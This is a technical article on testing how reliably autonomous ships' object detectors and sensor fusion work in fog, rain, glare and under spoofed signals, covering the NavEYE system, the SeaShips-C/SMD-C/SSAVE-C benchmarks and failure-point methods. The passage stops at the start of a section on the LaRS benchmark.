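# Robustness testing of object detection on autonomous ships: bad weather, false signals and proof of safety

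## How an autonomous ship detects other objects, and what a robustness test measures

An autonomous ship can operate, to varying degrees, without human interaction. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, calls it a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS), hence the name of the IMO's MASS Code. Some autonomous ships carry a crew that supervises an automatic system, and others run with nobody aboard. All of them have to find other vessels, buoys and floating objects, estimate where these are going, and keep clear of them.

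Object detection software takes in a sensor's data and gives a position, a class such as "ship" or "buoy", and a confidence score for each object it finds. Most current camera detectors are neural networks trained on thousands of images in which people have drawn boxes around the vessels. A robustness test measures how much a detector's performance drops when the incoming data are false or worse than the training images.

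People have always done this job on ships, and the law sets a standard for it. Rule 5 of the international collision regulations (COLREGs) requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out at all times, "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means appropriate" to the conditions, in order to make a full appraisal of the situation and of the risk of collision (*COLREG*, 2026). The rule applies in any visibility, and US inland law has the same wording (FindLaw, *Look-out (Rule 5)*, 2025).

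Rule 5 sets no detection rate or minimum range, so a system cannot satisfy it by scoring 95% on a set of photographs. The rule also covers hearing, and a system of cameras and radar cannot detect the sound signals ships make in fog unless it also has microphones.

### What each sensor contributes

Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility*, compare the usual shipboard sensors by resolution, range and sources of interference. The visible-light camera is cheap and gives the most detail, which makes it the best sensor for telling what an object is, but it needs light and clear air. The standard model of haze gives the brightness of a pixel as $g = ft + A(1-t)$, where $f$ is its brightness in clear air, $A$ is the brightness of the haze, and $t$ is the fraction of the object's light that gets through. The contrast between a boat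 and the water beside it is therefore multiplied by $t$. If a tenth of the light gets through, a boat that is 50 grey levels darker than the sea in clear air appears only 5 levels darker, a difference that waves and sensor noise can easily hide. *Navigating the Uncharted Waters* (2025) notes that glare, reflections and spray on the lens also degrade the image.

A thermal camera records infrared radiation, so it works at night. Its images are coarser, typically 640 by 512 pixels. Heavy rain weakens the signal, and a warm background can hide a warm target.

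Radar sends out radio waves and measures the echo. Unlike a single camera, it measures distance directly. *Enhancing the dependability of autonomous surface vehicles through robustness benchmarking* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives its range as 40 m to 72 nautical miles. Echoes from sea waves, called sea clutter, can hide targets that reflect weakly, such as wooden boats and floating debris. Ships use two main radar bands. S-band has the longer wavelength and works better in rain, but its resolution is coarser. X-band detects small craft better but loses more signal to rain and snow. Liu and colleagues write in their survey that X-band "will fail in poor visibility", which seems too strong, since their own comparison lists only attenuation by rain and snow.

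Even X-band radar measures bearing coarsely. Its angular resolution of 0.5 to 1 degree equals a width of 16 to 32 m at one nautical mile, so two boats side by side can return a single echo. A camera with a 60-degree lens and 1,920 pixels across resolves about 0.03 degrees. The main reason for combining the two is that radar measures distance well and the camera measures direction well.

Lidar works like radar but uses laser pulses instead of radio waves, with a range resolution of about 2 cm. It reaches roughly 200 m, less in bad weather. Lidar suits berthing, but a ship at a sea speed of 15 knots covers 200 m in 26 seconds, which leaves very little time to avoid an object.

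The remaining two receive radio signals. Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS, give the ship its own position but do not detect other objects. Through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), each ship broadcasts its identity, position, course and speed by radio. Weather hardly affects AIS, and it can reveal a ship that no camera could pick out. But it covers only vessels that use it, and crews can switch it off. *Digital Twin for Autonomous Surface Vessels* (2024) describes AIS as a system mainly for commercial ships, with time stamps that are not always in order, and Wang and colleagues note that private yachts and fishing vessels may not have it. Because the reported position normally comes from the sender's GNSS receiver, a false satellite signal can corrupt both a ship's own position and the positions that its neighbours broadcast.

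### From detections to a manoeuvre

A detection is one box in one frame, or one echo in one sweep. Tracking software joins successive detections into a path. It predicts where the object should be next, often with a Kalman filter (a standard method for updating an estimate as noisy measurements arrive), and looks for a new detection nearby. Tracking can bridge a single missed frame, but a long run of misses ends the track. Small boats in poor light tend to be missed many times in a row.

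Sensor fusion then combines the tracks from different sensors into one estimate per object. *NavEYE* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete chain of this kind, with data from a ship off Zhoushan, China. The software first pairs AIS reports with radar echoes. It takes the differences in latitude, longitude, speed and course, divides each by its expected error, rejects pairs whose mismatch exceeds a threshold, and picks the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total mismatch. It averages each pair into one position. It then matches these positions to the boxes in the camera image, using the bearing (from the box's horizontal position) and the distance (from how low the box sits). The screen then shows the ship with a name, a speed and a collision warning.

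The warning rests on two numbers. The distance at the closest point of approach (DCPA) is the smallest distance that two ships will reach if both hold course and speed; the time to closest point of approach (TCPA) is how long that will take. With $\mathbf{r}$ the position of the other vessel relative to one's own ship and $\mathbf{v}$ its relative velocity,

$$\mathrm{TCPA} = -\frac{\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{|\mathbf{v}|^2}, \qquad \mathrm{DCPA} = |\mathbf{r} + \mathbf{v}\,\mathrm{TCPA}|.$$

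For example, a ship might be heading due north at 15 knots with a boat drifting one nautical mile ahead, 185 m to the right of its track. The ship will reach its closest point of approach in 4 minutes (the TCPA), at a distance of 185 m (the DCPA). When both values are small, the ship needs to change course or speed, and the avoidance software selects a change within the collision regulations and the ship's turning ability.

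Errors in earlier steps directly affect these figures. When the NavEYE researchers simulated a loss of AIS and let the system switch directly to radar, the tracked ship's position jumped by 210 m. In the example, a sideways error of that size would change the boat's DCPA to 395 m, which looks comfortable, or 25 m, which is a collision for most ships, depending on its direction. Blending the old track into the new one cut the jump to 23 m, but the old track's weight decays as $e^{-0.5\Delta t}$. If $\Delta t$ is in seconds, as the system's one-second cycle suggests, the weight drops below 1% in about ten seconds. After that, the output is effectively the radar position, including any radar error.

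An error in an object's estimated course causes a position error that grows as the object travels. Even with both sensors working, the average course error in NavEYE was 9.9 degrees, which displaces the predicted position by more than 600 m over two nautical miles.

The fusion step also determines what effect a false report can have. Liu and colleagues describe NavEYE as giving radar more weight at short range, but their published constants do not produce this. With those values, AIS gets over 99.9% of the weight in the averaged position at any distance, and an AIS report can be some 1.7 km north or south of a radar echo and still be paired with it if everything else agrees. A ship that broadcast a position a few hundred metres off would then shift its own fused track, a weakness that testing the camera would not reveal. The running system may use other values, since its fused positions had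 a typical error of 70 m against 87 m for AIS alone, and near-total reliance on AIS could hardly yield that improvement.

### A six-metre boat at one nautical mile

Even in perfect weather, distant objects are hard for cameras to detect because they cover few pixels. The focal length of a lens in pixels is the image width divided by twice the tangent of half the field of view. For a 60-degree lens and an image 1,920 pixels wide, that gives $1920 / (2\tan 30^\circ) \approx 1{,}663$. An object's width in the image is the focal length times its real width, divided by its distance. A boat 6 m long, broadside on at one nautical mile (1,852 m), therefore spans $1{,}663 \times 6 / 1{,}852$, or about 5 pixels. A 200 m cargo ship at the same distance spans about 180. With NavEYE's real camera, which has a field of view of 62.8 degrees, the small boat would span 5.1 pixels.

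A ship at 15 knots covers that mile in 4 minutes. At half a mile, the boat is 11 pixels wide and 2 minutes remain. At about 310 m, 40 seconds away, it is 32 pixels wide and starts to have a recognisable shape. If the boat is heading towards the ship at 15 knots, these times halve. In that time, the software has to detect the boat, follow it long enough for the track to be reliable, compute DCPA and choose a manoeuvre, and the ship has to respond to the helm.

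Many detectors shrink the image before processing it, which makes the problem worse. A common input size is 640 by 640 pixels, at which the 5-pixel boat is less than 2 pixels wide. Liang, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on *WUTDet*, a dataset of 100,576 ship images from the Zhoushan waters. One detector, built on a network called VMamba-T, scored 3.7 out of 100 on small ships at 640 by 640 and 34.5 at 1,333 by 800, but the larger size slowed it from 7.9 frames per second to 3.0.

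### Precision, recall and mAP50

A missed detection is a real object for which the detector gives no valid box. A false alarm is a box that matches no real object. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, so false alarms lower precision and missed detections lower recall.

A detector's box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and the usual threshold is one half.

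Suppose a few test images contain four vessels and the detector returns five boxes. In order of confidence, they are right (0.95), right (0.90), wrong (0.70), right (0.60) and wrong (0.40). The fourth vessel gets no box. If the ship's software acts only on boxes with a confidence above 0.5, four boxes count and three of them are right, so precision and recall are both 75%. Raising the limit to 0.8 removes the false alarm and increases precision to 100%, but recall falls to 50% because the correct box at 0.60 is also removed.

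Average precision covers all these settings at once. It is the mean, over all vessels, of the precision at the point in the list where the detector finds each vessel, with zero for any vessel it never finds. Here it is $(1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4 = 0.69$. Mean average precision at 50% overlap (mAP50) is this figure averaged over the object classes and usually multiplied by 100. It is a fair way to compare detectors, but it does not give the number of boats that a ship will miss, because a ship runs at one confidence limit and mAP50 combines results from all of them.

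The overlap rule also penalizes small box errors much more on small boats than on large ships. If the true box is 5 by 3 pixels and the detector's box is the same size but one pixel too far right and one too low, the boxes share 8 of the 22 pixels they cover together, an overlap of 0.36. This counts as both a missed detection and a false alarm, even though the detector found the boat. The same error on a ship of 180 by 30 pixels leaves an overlap of 0.93. A low score on small boats therefore combines undetected boats with slightly misplaced boxes, and only the undetected boats matter much for avoiding a collision.

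### How an average hides the small boat

An average over all objects mostly reflects the kinds of object that are common in the test images. Liang and colleagues counted object sizes in the public version of SeaShips, a widely used dataset of 7,000 images. Only 15 of its 9,221 labelled ships are small (covering less than 32 by 32 pixels), so missing all of them would lower a detector's recall by at most 0.16 percentage points. In their own dataset 35% of the ships are small, and the scores below show the gap in detection between small and larger ships. These scores use a stricter version of mAP50 that averages over ten overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

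| Detector (input size) | All ships | Small ships | Large ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-S (640 × 640) | 62.5 | 33.5 | 87.2 |
| YOLOv6-S (640 × 640) | 64.0 | 36.8 | 87.2 |
| DINO-4scale (several sizes) | 65.2 | 49.5 | 82.6 |
| DEIM-D-FINE-S (several sizes) | 71.8 | 56.7 | 88.4 |

YOLOv6-S and DINO-4scale are about a point apart overall, but nearly 13 points apart on small ships, and on large ships the order reverses. The overall scores in the first column therefore show almost nothing about how the two models compare on small craft, which are the hardest to find by other means because they may carry no AIS and return a weak radar echo.

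Precision measured on such datasets also misses false alarms in empty scenes. Liang and colleagues removed all images without a ship, as well as badly blurred ones, so the only false alarms counted are those in frames that also contain a real vessel. Offshore, a camera may look at empty water for hours. At one frame per second, a detector that mistakes a wave crest for a boat once in a thousand frames would raise a false alarm about every 17 minutes. An mAP50 figure cannot predict that rate if every test image contains a ship.

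### Bad weather, false signals and attacks on the model

Robustness tests fall into three groups, by what goes wrong with the data and whether anyone intends it.

Natural corruption is unplanned damage to images, such as fog, glare, blur, sensor noise or drops on the lens. A test compares scores on clean and damaged data, often as the share of its clean mAP50 that a detector keeps. The comparison works only if everything else stays the same, which it usually does not in photographs of real weather. In Liang and colleagues' results, every detector scored higher on the foggy images than on the normal ones (67.1 against 61.7 for YOLOv8-S), although they write that every detector got worse in fog. Fog is unlikely to help a camera. More likely, it also hides distant ships from the people who label the images, so the hard cases drop out of the test. The foggy images average 2.9 labelled ships each,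 and the normal ones 4.0. Adding artificial fog to a clear image avoids this problem because the ships are already labelled, but the fog is only as good as the formula used to generate it.

Falsified signals are deliberate and may leave the camera image unchanged. Jamming masks a radio signal with noise, and spoofing replaces it with a false one that the receiver accepts. The camera detector may keep its full mAP50 while the ship's estimate of its own position, or another ship's, is wrong by a mile. Tests therefore need to check whether the system detects that AIS and radar disagree, how soon it does so, and which of them it then follows. Jamming is easier to detect than spoofing because data stop arriving, whereas spoofed data can look normal.

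In an adversarial attack, someone alters an input, an object or the training data to make the learned model err, for instance with a pattern on a hull that makes the detector overlook the ship. Wang and colleagues separate robustness to such attacks from robustness to natural corruption. The distinction matters in practice because fog does not target the detector's weaknesses, so an average over many foggy images is informative. An attacker searches for the one change that works, and good average results under random noise do not rule out that such a change exists. Attacks are also harder to include in a calculation of accidents per year, because they have no frequency that one can look up for a given route, as weather does.

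### Testing a detector and testing a ship

A detector test needs only stored images, the correct bounding boxes for those images and a computer. It is cheap and repeatable, and it can cover thousands of scenes, but it doesn't test how the ship uses the boxes that the detector produces.

NavEYE's camera detector reached an mAP50 of 94.0. The system then matched AIS and radar data to each detected ship, and it did so correctly for 96.5% of the labelled pairs in open water, 80.4% in ports and anchorages, and 74.9% in narrow channels, where ships line up behind one another and have the least room to manoeuvre. A ship that the camera detects correctly can therefore be assigned another ship's course and speed. These results are for normal visibility; Liu and colleagues state that their data lack fog, rain and strong backlight. They checked fused positions against the logged track of only one ship,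 a 62 m ferry. The system issues warnings but does not steer the ship.

How much a camera failure matters also depends on the ship's other sensors. Losing sight of a steel ship in fog does little harm if radar has tracked it for ten miles, but losing sight of a wooden boat without AIS matters a great deal. A detector's score under corruption cannot distinguish these cases because it doesn't account for the other sensors.

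A test of the whole ship measures how far away an object was when the system first held a steady track on it, how much time was left when the ship acted, and what distance it kept. These outcomes are closer to the full appraisal that Rule 5 requires, and they also reflect the ship's own choices, such as its speed. Rule 6 requires a safe speed, and a ship that slows from 15 knots to 7.5 when its cameras degrade takes 8 minutes instead of 4 to cover a nautical mile, so it has more time to act with the same detector. But such trials are slow and expensive, each adds only a few encounters, and crews cannot schedule fog.

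## Synthetic image damage: the SeaShips-C, SMD-C and SSAVE-C benchmark

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark for ships by artificially damaging clear photographs from three public datasets in 25 ways, at five levels of severity each. They then measured how much of its accuracy on the clear photographs each of 13 detectors kept on the damaged ones.

Fifteen of the 25 corruptions come from ImageNet-C, a test that Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019 for image classifiers (programs that name the main object in a picture but do not locate it). Michaelis and colleagues then applied the same corruptions to object detection, according to *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images* (2023). That paper counts 19 corruptions in ImageNet-C, four more than the ship benchmark takes from it.

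Wang and several of the same co-authors had already tried ImageNet-C's corruptions on ship images in *Navigating the Waters of Object Detection* (2024). The 2026 benchmark adds rain, drops on the lens, sun glare and occlusion (something blocking the view of the ship). It also adds five fixed mixtures of two corruptions each, and a sixth mixture drawn at random for each image.

### How the software damages a picture

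The team kept the original settings for the ImageNet-C corruptions. Four of these corruptions concern light (brightness, contrast and two kinds of sensor noise), four concern weather (snow, frost, fog and the blur of a frosted window), three are blurs from focus or camera movement, and four come from digital processing, such as JPEG compression. The new rain corruption is a layer of thin streaks tilted by up to 20 degrees either way, with 2,000 streaks at level 1 and 4,500 at level 5.

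Drops on the lens take more work to simulate, because each drop bends light like a small lens. The software models a pane of glass in front of the camera, with the photograph as a flat backdrop further away, and scatters drops shaped like slices of a sphere over the glass. It then traces a ray of light for each pixel. If the ray meets no drop, the pixel stays the same. If the ray passes through a drop, it bends at the water's surface, and the pixel takes the colour of the point where the bent ray hits the backdrop. Near a drop's edge, some rays cannot leave the water, and the software paints those pixels black, which reproduces the dark rim of a real drop. Finally, it blurs the drops, since a camera focused on a distant ship cannot also focus on the glass. Each photograph gets one pattern of 300 drops. Level 1 shows 60 of them, and each further level adds 60 more.

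To simulate sun glare, the software picks a point on the upper edge of the box around a ship. It creates a glow over that point by stacking discs whose radii grow in steps of 3 pixels, with brightness increasing towards the centre. It then adds four thin, randomly rotated diamonds through the same point to imitate the spikes of light in a photograph of the sun. In an image 1,080 pixels high, the largest disc has a radius of 50 pixels at level 1 and 90 at level 5, while the diamonds lengthen from 300 to 540 pixels.

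For occlusion, the software covers a square patch of the picture. The patch is 15% of the area of the ship's box at levels 1 and 2, 30% at levels 3 and 4, and 50% at level 5. It lies beside the ship at level 1, partly over it at levels 2 and 3, and wholly inside the box at levels 4 and 5.

The fixed mixtures are rain with fog, frost with fog, raindrops with low contrast, noise with low contrast, and sun glare with motion blur. The two effects in a mixture always have the same level.

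### Three sets of photographs and four families of detector

SeaShips, the largest source, has images of six types of ship, all taken by cameras on shore. The Singapore Maritime Dataset (SMD) provides 51 videos in visible light. Because several of its ten classes have very few examples, the team reduced the task for SMD to telling objects from background. SSAVE has 827 images from Belgian inland waterways, taken from a barge or a drone, and includes markers and other small obstacles as well as ships. The suffix "-C" marks the damaged version of each set.

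Three of the detector families (YOLOv8, SSD and NanoDet-Plus) use convolutional networks, which analyse an image by combining information from small neighbouring patches. The fourth, RT-DETR, adds a transformer, which compares distant parts of the image directly. The team trained each model only on clean images, using the model's default settings, and repeated the training and testing five times.

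The measure of robustness is relative mAP50. For a corruption $c$ it is

$$\mathrm{rmAP}^{50}_c = \frac{1}{5}\,\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \mathrm{mAP}^{50}_{s,c}}{\mathrm{mAP}^{50}} \times 100\%,$$

where $\mathrm{mAP}^{50}_{s,c}$ is the detector's score under that corruption at level $s$, and the denominator is its score on clean images. YOLOv8n, the smallest YOLOv8 model, scores 99.3 on clean SeaShips images. At reduced contrast it averages about 56.6 over the five levels, so it keeps 57.0% and loses 43.0%. A second average, over all 25 corruptions, gives the overall score.

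| SeaShips-C, share of clean mAP50 kept (%) | YOLOv8n | YOLOv8x | NanoDet-Plus-m | RT-DETR-R50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 corruptions | 79.1 | 85.4 | 72.4 | 84.6 |
| Fog | 95.0 | 98.2 | 72.5 | 99.4 |
| Rain | 78.2 | 90.0 | 88.7 | 75.5 |
| Snow | 59.3 | 74.9 | 52.4 | 58.4 |
| Zoom blur | 62.3 | 66.3 | 77.8 | 51.9 |
| Sun glare | 95.5 | 96.7 | 92.0 | 95.7 |
| Raindrops | 98.3 | 99.3 | 93.6 | 99.3 |
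| Contrast | 57.0 | 69.6 | 49.2 | 93.8 |
| Contrast with raindrops | 40.5 | 52.4 | 25.9 | 67.9 |

YOLOv8x, the largest YOLOv8 model, and RT-DETR-R50 are less than a point apart overall. But RT-DETR-R50 is 24 points better at low contrast and more than 14 points worse in rain, snow and zoom blur. Someone choosing a detector for a foggy coast would want to compare the scores for each type of image damage.

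The overall score also gives JPEG compression the same weight as fog. Eight of the 25 corruptions reduce YOLOv8n's performance by less than 2%, and over the other 17 it keeps about 70% of its performance. Neither figure predicts how well the detector would work on a voyage, because that depends on how much time the ship spends in each condition.

The gap between fog (95.0%) and contrast (57.0%) for YOLOv8n is odd, because fog mainly reduces a picture's contrast. A photograph contains no distances, so software that works from the photograph alone cannot make the fog thicker for ships that are further away. Lowering the contrast pulls every pixel towards an average grey, and the haze formula has the same effect when the haze is that grey and every object is equally far away. The contrast row may therefore be a better guide to performance in thick fog than the fog row.

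### Larger models keep more

All five sizes of YOLOv8 score 99.2 or 99.3 on clean SeaShips images, so clean images are not enough to rank them. On the corrupted images of SeaShips-C, the share of their clean score that they keep rises steadily with model size, from 79.1% to 85.4%. It also rises with size on SMD-C, from 71.3% to 81.7%, and on SSAVE-C, from 74.6% to 84.6%. The other three model families show the same trend on SeaShips-C.

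A larger model helps much more with some kinds of damage than with others. On SMD-C, the share kept rises from 52.6% with the smallest YOLOv8 to 77.0% with the largest at low contrast, but only from 46.1% to 51.0% under shot noise (the grain that appears when little light reaches the sensor). The largest RT-DETR does no better in rain than the smallest, keeping 75.5% compared with 76.1%.

Larger models are slower, however. On the same type of graphics card, YOLOv8n processes 153 images per second and YOLOv8x about 56. The lower rate is usually fast enough for a ship, which moves only 14 cm between frames at 15 knots. Unless power or hardware is limited, there is therefore little reason to put the smallest model on a ship.

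### Why two kinds of damage can be worse than their sum

Drops on the lens alone reduce YOLOv8n's detection performance by 1.7%, and low contrast alone reduces it by 43.0%. Together they reduce it by 59.5%, which is more than the 44.7% sum of the separate losses.

The likely reason is that a detector can lose some confidence in a ship and still find it, so small losses do not lower its score. Suppose a ship's software acts on detections with a confidence above 0.5, and the detector gives a cargo ship 0.9 in a clean picture. If raindrops and low contrast each take off 0.25, the ship still gets 0.65 with either one and counts as found. With both, it gets 0.4 and the software ignores it. Real confidences do not subtract this neatly. Still, Wang and colleagues show an example in which a YOLOv8 model finds a cargo ship behind level-2 raindrops alone and at level-2 contrast alone, but misses it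 when both are present.

Their paper states that the effect of mixing is neither additive nor multiplicative. One can check this by multiplying the shares of its performance that YOLOv8n keeps under each type of damage alone. The product is the share it would keep under both if they acted independently.

| Mixture (YOLOv8n, SeaShips-C) | Kept under each alone (%) | Product (%) | Kept under both (%) |
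|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast, raindrops | 57.0, 98.3 | 56.0 | 40.5 |
| Frost, fog | 54.1, 95.0 | 51.4 | 41.7 |
| Sun glare, motion blur | 95.5, 98.3 | 93.9 | 92.3 |
| Rain, fog | 78.2, 95.0 | 74.3 | 74.6 |
| Gaussian noise, contrast | 76.1, 57.0 | 43.4 | 52.2 |

Only two of the five mixtures are clearly worse than the product of their separate effects, and noise with low contrast is milder. Averaging may explain part of that mildness. If two corruptions each leave 100% of performance at a mild level and 20% at a severe one, each averages 60%, and the product of the averages is 36%. But multiplying level by level gives 100% and 4%, which average 52%. The products in the table are therefore, if anything, too low. This strengthens the evidence that contrast with raindrops is worse than its product, and weakens the evidence that noise with contrast is milder.

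On SMD-C, adding fog to rain helps YOLOv8n, which keeps 63.4% in rain alone but 69.8% in rain with fog, perhaps because the fog makes the rain streaks fainter. The next larger model shows no such gain. A test engineer therefore can't predict the result for a mixture from the results for its parts and has to test the mixtures that a ship will meet.

Wang and colleagues describe their mixtures as the first of their kind. *Benchmarking the Robustness of UAV Tracking Against Common Corruptions* (2024) had already introduced composite corruptions for tracking from drones, so the claim can be true at most for ships.

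### A higher relative score with more missed objects

YOLOv8n keeps 74.6% of its accuracy on SSAVE-C and 71.3% on SMD-C, so by relative score it copes slightly better on the Belgian waterways. But its clean scores are very different, at 79.9 on SSAVE and 98.5 on SMD. Multiplying them out gives

$$0.746 \times 79.9 \approx 60 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.713 \times 98.5 \approx 70.$$

In absolute terms, the detector scores 10 points lower on the set where it looks more robust. Dividing by the clean score is reasonable if the aim is to isolate the effect of the damage, but it leaves out the boats that the detector misses in clear air. Those are just as dangerous to a ship as the boats it misses in rain.

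The division can also give a weak detector a high relative score. A detector that finds only large, close ships in clean images has few difficult detections to lose, and large ships remain fairly easy to detect in damaged images. A requirement for a ship should therefore set a minimum absolute score for each condition and use the relative score to diagnose where the losses come from.

Even the absolute figures for SSAVE and SMD are not fully comparable. Mistaking a barge for a cutter counts as an error on SSAVE, while on SMD a detection counts as correct if the box fits, whatever the type of object.

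### Weak points in the design

The published totals are 17,500 images for SeaShips-C, 3,325 for SMD-C and 2,075 for SSAVE-C. Dividing by the 25 corruptions gives 700, 133 and 83 different photographs. These totals must leave out the five levels, since 3,325 does not divide evenly by 125. If each of the 83 SSAVE photographs held one vessel and a detector found 80% of the vessels, the standard error would be 4.4 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 71% to 89%. SSAVE images often hold several objects, which reduces the error somewhat, though objects in one picture share the same light and background. Retraining five times does not reduce this error, because all five runs are tested on the same photographs. Frames from one SMD video resemble each other, so the 133 SMD frames may contain far fewer than 133 independent scenes.

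Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they set the severity levels of the new corruptions largely by eye. They calibrated the rain streaks on an existing set of rain images, but no level corresponds to a rainfall in millimetres per hour or a visibility in miles. Level 3 rain and level 3 frost are therefore equally severe only in that both are in the middle of a scale, and a finding that frost is worse than rain depends on how much frost was added to the images.

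Keeping ImageNet-C's settings also makes blur less damaging, because SeaShips images are 1,080 pixels high, while classifier tests normally use pictures 224 pixels across. A blur a few pixels wide ruins detail in the small picture but barely affects a ship 180 pixels long in the large one. This probably explains part of the 98.9% that YOLOv8n keeps under defocus blur. A boat 5 pixels wide would be much harder to detect under the same blur, but tests on SeaShips can hardly show this because the dataset contains almost no small ships.

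The sun glare test is too hard in one respect, because it always places the glare on the target, where real glare only sometimes falls. It is also too easy, because the disc covers little more than 1% of a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel image at level 5, and the software draws no reflection on the water, even though the paper justifies the corruption by the way water intensifies glare. The 95.5% that YOLOv8n keeps is therefore weak evidence that it can detect objects when the camera faces a low sun.

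Using the label to place the glare also matters for training. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers can use the corruption code to make extra training images, separate from the test images. Every star of light in these images would have a ship directly beneath it, so a network could learn to report a ship wherever a star appears. Placing the glare at random would avoid this.

The occlusion score has a smaller flaw. Level 1 makes up a fifth of the average, even though the patch does not touch the ship at that level. YOLOv8n keeps 86.3% of its performance under occlusion. If level 1 does not lower its performance, it keeps about 83% over the four levels at which something blocks the view.

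Shore cameras recorded all of the SeaShips images and 40 of the 51 SMD videos. These cameras do not roll or pitch, and bow spray does not reach them. SSAVE includes views from a moving barge, but it is the smallest set and shows inland water. The benchmark also tests only cameras. Wang and colleagues want to extend it to several sensors, but they say that suitable public data are scarce.

The models were trained without deliberately damaged images, apart from the default image variations in each software package. The scores therefore describe standard detectors, and a shipbuilder might achieve considerably better results with targeted training.

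### Whether synthetic results carry over to real weather

Wang and colleagues anticipate the objection that computer-made damage may not predict performance in real weather. They reply, citing two studies, that improvements on artificial benchmarks have already carried over to real conditions.

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) tested image classifiers. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr to compare synthetic and real damage directly. Every method that had helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs, which is good evidence that results on synthetic damage carry over to real blur. They made no such comparison for fog, rain or glare.

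Their other tests were less encouraging. A network trained to classify shopfronts in North America had an error rate of 27.2% there and 56.7% in France, and the most helpful training with artificially altered images only reduced the French figure to 55.4%. On photographs of clothing, a standard network scored 77.6 under its training conditions, 39.4 when the garments were small in the picture and 41.2 when they were largely hidden. Small and partly hidden targets are routine at sea, but a larger network, the remedy that works best in the ship benchmark, only raised these two scores to 40.0 and 42.0. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that no method they evaluated consistently improves robustness. Wang and colleagues claim much more than this when they write that the study shows ImageNet-C performance "reliably predicts real-world robustness".

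*Common Corruptions for Enhancing and Evaluating Robustness in Air-to-Air Visual Object Detection* (Arsenos, Karampinis et al., 2024) is closer to the ship's problem because it deals with detecting other aircraft from the air. Arsenos and colleagues applied seven synthetic corruptions to aerial images and compared eight detectors. They report that further training on corrupted images improved detection in real flights, which supports using synthetic damage in training.

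Wang and colleagues propose the benchmark as a check before deployment under functional safety standards. For its results to justify approving a detector, one that keeps 57% in synthetic haze should keep roughly 57% in real haze, or at least the detector that does better in the test should also do better at sea. Neither study establishes this for ships. Wang and colleagues' section on real-world alignment covers only missed ships, false alarms, wrong classes and misplaced boxes in synthetic pictures, and they call for empirical work on the question in their conclusion. Photographs of real bad weather, like those in the LaRS benchmark, allow a more direct check.

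### Looking for the point of failure

An average over five levels also leaves out what a ship's operating limits need, namely how bad the weather can get before the camera stops being reliable. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, propose a way to find that point for cars. They start from a clear picture and increase the strength $i$ of an artificial weather effect from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.025. At each step they compare the detector's output with its output on the clear picture. The first strength at which the class changes, or the box moves too far, is the first failure coefficient:

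$$\mathrm{FFC}(x) = \min\{\, i : M(x) \not\approx M(\phi(x,i)) \,\}.$$

Here $M$ is the detector and $\phi(x,i)$ is the picture $x$ with weather of strength $i$. The detector's score is the average over all pictures.

They tested it with four detectors, seven weather and lighting effects and 100 pictures, 60 of them from dashboard cameras. Faster R-CNN, a slower detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them, averaged 71.9%, against 43.0% and 43.5% for two YOLO models. This contradicts Arsenos and colleagues, who found multi-stage and transformer detectors the most fragile. The ship benchmark also differs from their findings, since the transformer-based RT-DETR did about as well as YOLOv8. The ranking of detector types on one benchmark is evidently a poor predictor of their ranking on another.

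In fog, Faster R-CNN's average point of failure was 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.184. Pettersen and Zhu take this to mean that the detector can be expected to fail above 70% fog. An operating limit of 70% would be much too generous, because the detector fails earlier on many pictures. If the failure points follow a normal distribution, half of them lie below 0.70 and about one in six lies below 0.52. A limit that allows failure on only one picture in a hundred would be near 0.27, but 100 pictures are too few to estimate that value with confidence.

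Other parts of the method would also need to change for ships. It follows only the best-recognised object in each picture, so it would not register the loss of a small boat beside a container ship that stays visible. It compares the detector's output with what the same detector found in the clean picture, so a boat missed in clear air never counts as a failure. The search also relies on conditions getting steadily harder, but with artificial snow the detectors' confidence fell sharply at the first step and then recovered, which Pettersen and Zhu attribute to the snow software.

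They also tested whether synthetic weather is useful for training, using detectors for a driverless racing car. The first round of training raised the average point of failure from 83.9% to 89.6%. Further rounds, including one with real bad-weather pictures, brought no further gain, and in snow even the best retrained model did slightly worse than the original (69.7% against 72.4%). The tests used the same weather software as the training, so the benefit may well be smaller in real weather.

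The largest gap is that nobody has yet tied the strength scale to measurable weather, and Pettersen and Zhu name this as a condition for practical use. For fog at sea the haze formula offers a way. Meteorologists define visibility $V$ as the distance over which 5% of the light gets through. For an object at distance $d$ in uniform fog, the fraction $t$ of its light that gets through is then

$$t = 0.05^{\,d/V}.$$

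Suppose a search of this kind, run separately for each size of vessel, showed that a detector can detect a 6 m boat at one nautical mile until $t$ falls to 0.3. Solving for $V$ gives about 2.5 nautical miles. The operating limits could then state that below a visibility of 2.5 miles the ship must not rely on its camera to detect such a boat a mile away. At half a mile the limit would be at most 1.25 miles, and probably less, since the boat also appears twice as wide. The ship can check such limits under way with an onboard visibility sensor.

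## Images recorded in real glare, fog and darkness: the LaRS benchmark

*LaRS* (Žust, Perš and Kristan, 2023) contains 4,006 labelled images of real scenes on lakes, rivers and seas, some in glare, rain, fog or darkness. The Maritime Computer Vision workshop (MaCVi) has used them in its competitions. Teams submit their obstacle detection software or its output, and a server scores it on images whose labels only the organisers have.

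Most of this software performs segmentation, which means it assigns every pixel to a category such as water, sky or obstacle instead of drawing boxes around objects. This suits a boat, because a shoreline or pier can't sensibly be enclosed in a box. An unfamiliar floating object still counts as an obstacle, as long as the software distinguishes it from water.

### How the team gathered and labelled the images

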